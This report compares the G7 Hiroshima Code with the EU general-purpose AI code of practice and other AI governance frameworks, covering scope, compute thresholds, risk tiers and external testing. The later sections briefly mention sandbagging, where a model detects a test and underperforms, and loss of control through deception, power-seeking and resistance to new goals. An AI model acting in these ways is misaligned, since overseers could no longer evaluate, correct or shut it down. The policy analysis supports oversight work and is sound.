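# How the G7 Hiroshima Code compares with the EU general-purpose AI code and other AI governance frameworks

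## What are the Hiroshima Code and the frameworks it is compared with?

The Hiroshima Code is a list of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The leaders of the G7 agreed on it in October 2023. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly how they follow the Code by answering a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

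Several other documents address many of the same topics as the Hiroshima Code. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A code of practice offers those companies one way to comply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to managing AI risks. A group of AI companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a Chinese standards committee has its own framework. Nearly all of these texts include testing, security and public disclosure, but only the EU rules carry fines.

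### The Hiroshima Code

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution in Washington, trace the Code to the G7 summit of May 2023. There the leaders responded to the rapid spread of generative AI by launching the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The process produced two texts with nearly identical headings. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses such systems. The G7 wrote the Code for developers, and it contains more detail, for instance on which dangers to test for and what to include in a public report on a new model. In brief, the eleven actions are:

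1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent external testing.
2. After release, watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Report publicly on what each system can and cannot do, and on its appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
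5. Write, apply and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management, including privacy policies.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, including for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).
7. Where technically feasible, develop watermarks or other means for users to recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks, and to investment in ways of reducing them.
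9. Give priority to AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The Code's wording is stronger for some actions than for others. Under action 1, organisations "commit" to consider a list of dangers when they test, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. Under action 3, they "should" publish a transparency report for every significant new release. Under action 11, the G7 only encourages them to act on data quality and copyright. None of this wording is legally binding. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may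 all endorse the Code, and each may match its effort to the size of the risk.

The G7 governments called on organisations to follow the Code while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and they left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. They therefore expected binding laws such as the AI Act. Obeying such a law is also consistent with the Code, since action 11 ends with a call to comply with applicable legal frameworks.

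### The OECD reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 promised to develop tools for monitoring the Code. Its digital ministers followed up on this promise in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, and the OECD helped to draft a questionnaire. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives 7 February 2025 as the date the final version opened. A completed questionnaire is a Hiroshima report, which the OECD publishes in full.

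Version 1 had 39 questions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance (how users learn that content comes from an AI)
- research and investment in safety
- the advancement of human and global interests

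The themes do not match the eleven actions one to one; technical standards, for example, have an action but no theme. The questions were open-ended, with no fixed format or page limit. An organisation could write about one model or the whole company. Bogen and colleagues think this freedom appeals to participants but makes their answers harder to compare.

Version 2.0 of the reporting framework came out on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), its main aim is to bring in small and medium-sized firms. Respondents now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers (organisations that put an AI system to use), so that they can concentrate on the questions relevant to their role. On the form in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, they choose from set answers instead of writing the essay-style answers invited by version 1, and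 they can name the tools and metrics they use from an existing OECD catalogue. The new version also takes account of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch, including Amazon, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation itself attests that its information is accurate. Its place on the OECD's list of participants is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. The OECD may ask for supporting material in private, and it may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without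 reporting, gives false information or acts contrary to its own report. Removal matters to a firm that values the listing, but without routine verification, the OECD would probably learn of a false answer only from outsiders or the firm's own staff.

### The EU's rules and its code of practice

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems by risk and, in a separate chapter, general-purpose AI models by capability. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), model providers must document relevant information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, must also take measures against severe dangers such as loss of human control. The Act applies to any company that offers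 its model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is the voluntary companion to these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and it appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out its three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a form on which any provider of a general-purpose model can record the information the Act requires.
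- **Copyright** contains practical steps toward the policy on EU copyright law that every such provider must have.
- **Safety and Security** covers the management of systemic risks, and concerns only the few providers whose models fall into that category.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole EU Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Any provider can use other means, because the duties come from the Act and the EU Code is one way to comply with them.

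The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission has been able to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and adds that a provider can be fined just for refusing to supply information. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

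### The NIST framework, the Seoul commitments and China's framework

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST framework) in January 2023, nine months before the Hiroshima Code. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector that design, build or use AI. Its guidance is arranged under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A July 2024 supplement applies these functions to generative AI. NIST does not certify or inspect organisations that follow the framework.

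The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are company promises that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen developers signed at first, and others joined later. Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This document explains which severe risks a company tests for, at what level of risk it acts and what it then does. The commitments have no legal force, and the two governments created no body to check them, so accountability depends mainly on what the companies publish and who reads it.

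China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second in September 2025. The framework classifies AI risks, pairs them with technical and organisational measures, and gives guidance to developers, service providers and users. It is not a law and contains no penalties. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the country's binding AI rules, which are in separate regulations.

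### Why anyone compares them

The frameworks apply largely to the same companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that filed the first Hiroshima reports (OECD, 2025), and Amazon, Cohere and Mistral AI are among those that pledged to report under version 2.0. All seven have signed the full EU Code and made the Seoul commitments. The NIST framework is open to any organisation. China's framework is a partial exception because it is aimed mainly at Chinese developers, though one of these, Zhipu AI, also signed in Seoul.

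A company in this position may have to describe the same security measures or tests several times, in different formats and for different readers. In October 2024, the G7 and the OECD published their plans for refining the draft questionnaire. The first item was to map existing reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication and streamline efforts, where possible". Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's discussions, supports this goal, arguing that it benefits firms operating in several jurisdictions.

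That goal is usually called interoperability, the degree to which work done for one framework can be reused for another. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it presented the new version's alignment with several risk management systems as a contribution to interoperability. On its reporting site, however, the OECD warns that participation "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". These statements are compatible because a company may be able to reuse much of its text and evidence but still have to prove separately that it has met each set of rules.

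### Crosswalks, differences and conflicts

The standard tool for finding out how much a company can reuse is a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. A single row on copyright might look like this:

| Hiroshima Code | AI Act and EU Code | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Action 11: the G7 encourages organisations to adopt appropriate safeguards that respect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content | Article 53 and the Copyright chapter: providers must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and the chapter offers practical ways to do so | Same topic; the EU duty is binding and more specific |

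A provider whose policy satisfies EU law has very likely also done what the G7 encourages on copyright. But a company could follow the G7 code by choosing its own "appropriate" safeguards and still lack the policy that the Act requires. A crosswalk with only the first two columns would not show this difference, and a reader could easily assume that the matched provisions are equivalent.

The copyright row shows a difference, where one rule demands more than the other and a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. Two rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, for example if one country required a developer to publish the details of a security flaw at once and another prohibited publication. A difference takes time and money to handle, but a conflict can force a company to choose between markets or run separate products in each. Voluntary texts such as the Hiroshima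 Code rarely force that choice, because a company can skip a voluntary action without breaking any law.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the starting date of the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service with updates to October 2026, says the Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, is the authoritative source and gives later dates. According to the text published there, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The presidents of both signed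 the regulation on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 leaders agree on the Hiroshima Code |
| March 2024 | G7 ministers commit to monitoring tools in the Trento Declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| July 2024 | NIST adds its supplement on generative AI |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
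| September 2024 | TC260 publishes the first version of China's framework |
| 7 February 2025 | The OECD opens version 1 of the Hiroshima questionnaire |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU Code appears |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | The second version of China's framework appears |
| 28 May 2026 | The OECD launches version 2.0 of the questionnaire |
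| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal carries Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 1 September 2026 | Cut-off for Hiroshima reports to enter the OECD's next analysis |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibitions that the 2026 regulation added begin to apply; generative systems already on the market before 2 August must now mark their output |

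## Do the frameworks cover the same developers and models?

The frameworks overlap most for the few companies, such as OpenAI, that train the most capable models. They overlap less for companies with mid-sized models, and less still for companies that adapt or use someone else's model.

### How each framework defines its scope

The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve as the base for many products) and generative AI. The G7 set no threshold or test for what counts as "most advanced", so each organisation decides for itself whether its systems qualify. This is workable because the code is voluntary, and an organisation that decides wrongly faces no legal consequence.

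The AI Act needs a more precise definition because fines depend on it. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality" and perform many different tasks competently. Companies cannot easily check their models against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation because some smaller models in its original examples were academic research projects that it did not think the Act should cover.

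The criterion is only an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, and neither is one that can only play chess or forecast the weather. A model below the compute threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

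Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments defined frontier AI in almost the same way, as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but they set no compute threshold. NIST's definition is far broader and covers any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, including spam filters.

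SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier models, sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's upper one.

| Framework | What it covers | Who it is for | Compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | The most advanced AI systems | Developers | None |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can perform a wide range of tasks | Providers on the EU market | 10²³, as an indication |
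| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models that match the most advanced | Providers on the EU market | 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Seoul commitments | General-purpose models or systems that match the most advanced | Companies that signed | None |
| NIST framework | Any AI system | Any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI | None |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | Developers | 10²⁶ |

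### Models and systems

The EU Code covers models, the NIST framework covers systems, and the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments cover both. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, with an interface, filters and perhaps tools such as a web browser. A firm that builds a legal research assistant on another company's model has made an AI system, so the EU Code does not apply to it, though other parts of the AI Act may.

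The Commission also defines "model" broadly. It treats a model as starting with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and counts any later changes by the same provider as part of the same model. Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code, by contrast, says developers should publish a transparency report for each significant new release. A provider that improves one model several times in a year could therefore keep a single set of EU documents up to date while publishing several reports under the G7 code.

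The Act can apply even to a model that a company keeps in-house. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026) gives companies the same warning in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Hiroshima Code covers unreleased systems more simply, because the G7 asks organisations to apply the Code's actions from design onward.

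### Capability and compute

All these frameworks are ultimately about capability, but it is hard to measure and nobody knows it for certain before training. Compute is easier to measure, and a company can estimate the total before training because it has to book its computing resources in advance.

The AI Act therefore uses training compute to identify models whose capabilities need examining. A provider that expects its model to cross 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished. It may argue at the same time, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission considers them part of how the provider manages the risk, which the model still poses. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers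 the case.

The European Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A provider whose model was at the frontier in 2024 could in principle argue later that the model no longer belongs in the category. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments have no such procedure. A company that thinks its model is not a frontier model can leave it out, and no authority will ask why.

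### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

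Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

- 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token
- 4.2 × 10¹¹ × 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total

This is 63 times the indicative threshold for general-purpose models, 63% of the threshold for systemic risk and about 6% of California's threshold. With the same design, the developer would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines describe the lower threshold, 10²³, as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data. This fits the formula, under which such a model reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

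### Which frameworks cover this model

Suppose a company sells the 70-billion-parameter model in the EU. A second company fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small amount of specialised data), and a third uses it unchanged in a customer service chatbot.

| | Developer | Company that fine-tunes | Company that only deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Only if it counts the model among the most advanced | Same judgement | No, the G7 wrote it for developers |
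| Hiroshima report, version 2.0 | Yes, if based in an eligible country | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Not for ordinary fine-tuning | No |
| EU duties for systemic risk | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No, unless the Commission designates the model and the changes are very large | No |
| Seoul commitments | Probably not | Probably not | No |
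| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |

The Transparency and Copyright chapters of the EU Code are relevant to the developer, but the Safety and Security chapter is not. If the developer releases the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and makes no money from it, it does not have to prepare the technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption would end if the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

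The Hiroshima Code is meant for the most advanced AI systems, and which models qualify is a matter of judgement. A model of this size probably would have qualified in 2023 but probably doesn't by late 2026, although its developer could still choose to follow the Code.

Under the Commission's rule for modifiers, the fine-tuning company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Here that means 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5 trillion tokens if it trains all the parameters. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, 5,000 times less, so few companies will exceed the threshold by accident. A company that does exceed it has to document only its changes and the new training data. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, the threshold applies only to outsiders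 and never turns the original provider's own further training into a new model.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, since developers often keep this secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed fallback values apply if the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these values as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback is about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The threshold is therefore 63 times lower for a company that cannot find out the original figure than for a competitor that modifies the same model and knows it. The consequences are heavier for models with systemic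 risk, because a modifier who exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

The deploying company has no duties as a model provider, although the AI Act's rules on AI systems may still apply to its chatbot. If it had paid a contractor to develop a general-purpose model and then sold that model under its own name, the Act would treat the company as the provider.

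### Who can file a Hiroshima report

The OECD decides who may report by country and does not look at the size of the model. Under the OECD's rules an organisation must be based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of these conditions:

- it is a member of the OECD
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative
- it adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence

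India, for instance, is outside the OECD but belongs to the Global Partnership, so the Indian firm Infosys can report. China meets none of the conditions. The AI Act applies according to where a company sells, so a Chinese developer with European customers has to follow the Act but cannot file a Hiroshima report.

Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire also changed who is likely to report, because it has separate roles for model developers, application developers and deployers. Companies that never train a model now have a form that fits their work. At least five of the organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 have also signed the EU Code. Many of the others could not use much of the Code because they have no general-purpose model of their own.

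The two groups are therefore becoming less alike. As more deployers report, an average over all Hiroshima reports will be less representative of the companies that train models. If only a minority of reporters described tests for biological weapons risks, for example, that might be because most reporters run chatbots or scheduling software. A fair comparison with the signatories of the EU Code has to start with the model developers alone, which readers can identify from the roles declared in version 2.0.

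### Do compute thresholds still find the most capable models?

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations misses many capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records. Its source is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). The figure includes the training that follows pre-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold.

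Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although a reputation for efficiency also benefits Anthropic.

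The EU already sets its threshold where Anthropic wants regulators to set it, at 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so its provider must notify the Commission, but the model falls below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The EU's threshold could still miss some strong models, since Anthropic says many of its own models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, which might also be less than 10²⁵.

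Compute has become a weaker guide to capability because developers now get more from each operation and rely on more kinds of training. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Developers have since turned to synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's output) and further training in step-by-step reasoning. Rules often don't count this compute. As an example of how much the later stages can matter, Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140. Anthropic did not test all models under identical conditions, so small differences on this index mean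 little.

The drawback of a low threshold is that it covers many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Anthropic's figures, however, are a reason to lower it. Both arguments can be right, because more efficient training allows more capable models to stay below a fixed threshold, while growth in computing power pushes more ordinary ones above it.

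No single compute threshold can solve both problems, which is a reason to use compute as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this approach, followed by evaluations and risk assessments, and regular updates to the threshold. The AI Act comes closer to this than a simple cut-off would, because providers can contest their classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Both routes depend on the AI Office having enough staff and expertise to judge capabilities case by case.

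The EU's compute threshold appears to be unchanged, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions no new one in its summary of the 2026 amendments. Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, without another round of legislation.

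## Where do the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code ask for the same thing?

Seven of the eleven actions in the Hiroshima Code have a counterpart in the EU Code, and the EU version is usually stricter. The EU Code has no commitments matching the other four, which cover marking AI-generated content, safety research, using AI to address the world's greatest challenges, and technical standards. It also contains duties that the G7 left out, mainly on copyright policy and on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

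The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists twelve EU commitments: one on documentation, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ten on safety and security, and its appendices give detailed rules on testing and protection against theft.

### The eleven actions side by side

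| Hiroshima action | Closest part of the EU Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Safety and Security, Commitments 1–5: safety framework, risk analysis, acceptance criteria, safety measures | Same subject, stricter in the EU |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Safety and Security, Measure 3.5 and Commitment 9: monitoring and incident tracking | Same subject, stricter in the EU |
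| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | Transparency, Commitment 1; Safety and Security, Commitments 7 and 10 | Same subject; the EU documents are more detailed but mostly not public |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Safety and Security, Commitment 9: incident reports to authorities | Same subject; stricter toward authorities, but no duty to share with other developers |
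| 5. Adopt and disclose governance policies | Safety and Security, Commitments 1 and 8: safety framework and allocation of responsibility | Same subject, stricter in the EU, except on privacy policies |
| 6. Invest in security | Safety and Security, Commitment 6 | Same subject, stricter in the EU, with an exemption for weaker models |
| 7. Help users recognise AI-generated content | None, though the AI Act has separate rules | No counterpart |
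| 8. Give priority to safety research | None | No counterpart |
| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | None | No counterpart |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Some encouragement, mainly on copyright | No counterpart as a duty |
| 11. Manage data quality, personal data and intellectual property | Copyright, Commitment 1; data questions in the Model Documentation Form | Same subject; stricter on copyright, but mainly a duty to document on data quality |

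The two codes do not set the same duty in any of the eleven pairs. Bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, come close. The G7 encourages companies to consider them, and the EU Code lists them as an example of a monitoring method and, "as appropriate", as one of its security measures.

These comparisons apply to models with systemic risk. For the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, only actions 3 and 11 have EU counterparts. A mid-sized developer that adopts the Hiroshima Code therefore commits to more on testing and security than the EU Code requires of it.

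Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, conclude that the EU Code formalises an existing international consensus, with copyright as the main exception. In their view, the EU differs from the G7 in how companies must act, through templates, deadlines and enforcement, and much less in what they must address. The table supports this for risk management, testing and security, but less so for actions 7 to 10, where the EU Code imposes no duty.

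Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, also found a large overlap between the Hiroshima Code and the rules of G7 members, but they thought the Code was not specific enough to be very useful in practice. Their article appeared five months before the final EU Code, so for the EU they could consider only the AI Act.

Some of the overlap is deliberate, because the AI Act requires the EU Code to take international approaches into account. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the code's first draft, describes the Act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima Code. The Hiroshima Code can have inspired only later additions to the Act, such as the chapter on general-purpose models, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the G7 agreed on its code.

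The EU Code is also imprecise in places. It often requires measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", and its glossary defines both terms only broadly. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

### Which risks a company must assess

Under action 1, organisations commit to consider seven groups of risk "as appropriate". EU signatories must always assess four specified systemic risks:

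- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks by a set procedure. Most of the G7's risks fit somewhere into this scheme:

| Risk in the Hiroshima Code | Treatment in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Specified risk |
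| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Part of the specified risk of losing control |
| Disinformation and threats to democratic values | Partly covered by the specified risk of harmful manipulation |
| Control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks on infrastructure belong to a specified risk; for the rest, the provider decides whether the risk is systemic |
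| Harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy | The provider considers them and decides whether they are systemic |
| Chain reactions that affect a city, a sector or a community | A characteristic that helps to identify systemic risks |

Loss of control is a broader risk than self-replication. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible causes include deception, power-seeking and resistance to new goals, none of which is on the G7's list.

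To find other systemic risks, a provider starts with a long list of candidates that includes discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A candidate is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale among those who build on or use the model. A provider could argue, for example, that biased hiring advice does not qualify because much weaker models can give it too. The Hiroshima Code is therefore broader on everyday harms, although its phrase "as appropriate" also leaves companies room to omit them.

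### Deciding in advance which risks are acceptable

On risk assessment, the codes differ most in what a company does with the results. EU signatories estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They then compare the risk with acceptance criteria already written into their safety framework. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities.

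Suppose a provider sets three tiers for cyber offence:

1. The model speeds up the work of a skilled hacker.
2. The model can break into ordinary company networks without help.
3. The model can do the same to a well-defended power grid.

The provider's safety framework might permit general release of a tier 1 model but limit a tier 2 model to vetted customers, with filters on its output. If tests place a new model just below tier 2, the provider must include a safety margin when deciding whether to treat it as tier 1, because the testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

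The provider chooses the tiers and the level of risk it will tolerate, and it must justify both. It must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The provider may revise the tiers, but it has to record how and why it changed them and send the new version to the AI Office. It could therefore relax a limit that blocked a profitable release, but the AI Office would see the change.

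The G7 also calls it "not acceptable" to develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but its code has no method for deciding when a risk is substantial. Two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions and both claim to follow the Hiroshima Code. The same could happen under the EU Code, because each provider sets its own risk tiers, but both companies would have to explain their reasoning to the AI Office.

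### Who tests the model

Action 1 includes internal and independent external testing, for example by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The G7 wants tests in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release. Action 1 does not define independence or say what access testers need. A company could therefore report that it uses external testing whether it hires a consultant for a week or gives a research institute full access for two months.

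The EU Code normally requires independent evaluators, as well as the provider, to test a model for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues define independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information, computing power and time, and 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Where appropriate, access includes a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them.

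The EU Code requires tests to be reproducible and to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Tests must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability. The Hiroshima Code sets no comparable standards for test quality.

A provider can do without external evaluators in two cases. One is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the provider knows well. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

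- it creates no materially different risk scenario
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences
- it has no known feature that would materially increase the risk

The reference model must have completed the EU Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model could often qualify, but the next flagship would normally score too high. Older reference models also become less useful as new models increasingly outperform those of mid-2025.

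The other exception applies when a provider looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot appoint any. The provider may then proceed without them, but it must treat the missing evidence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must explain the failed search to the AI Office. This exception is easier to abuse, because a provider that offers unattractive terms may find no evaluators willing to accept them. How often providers use it will probably depend on how many qualified evaluators exist and how closely the AI Office checks the searches.

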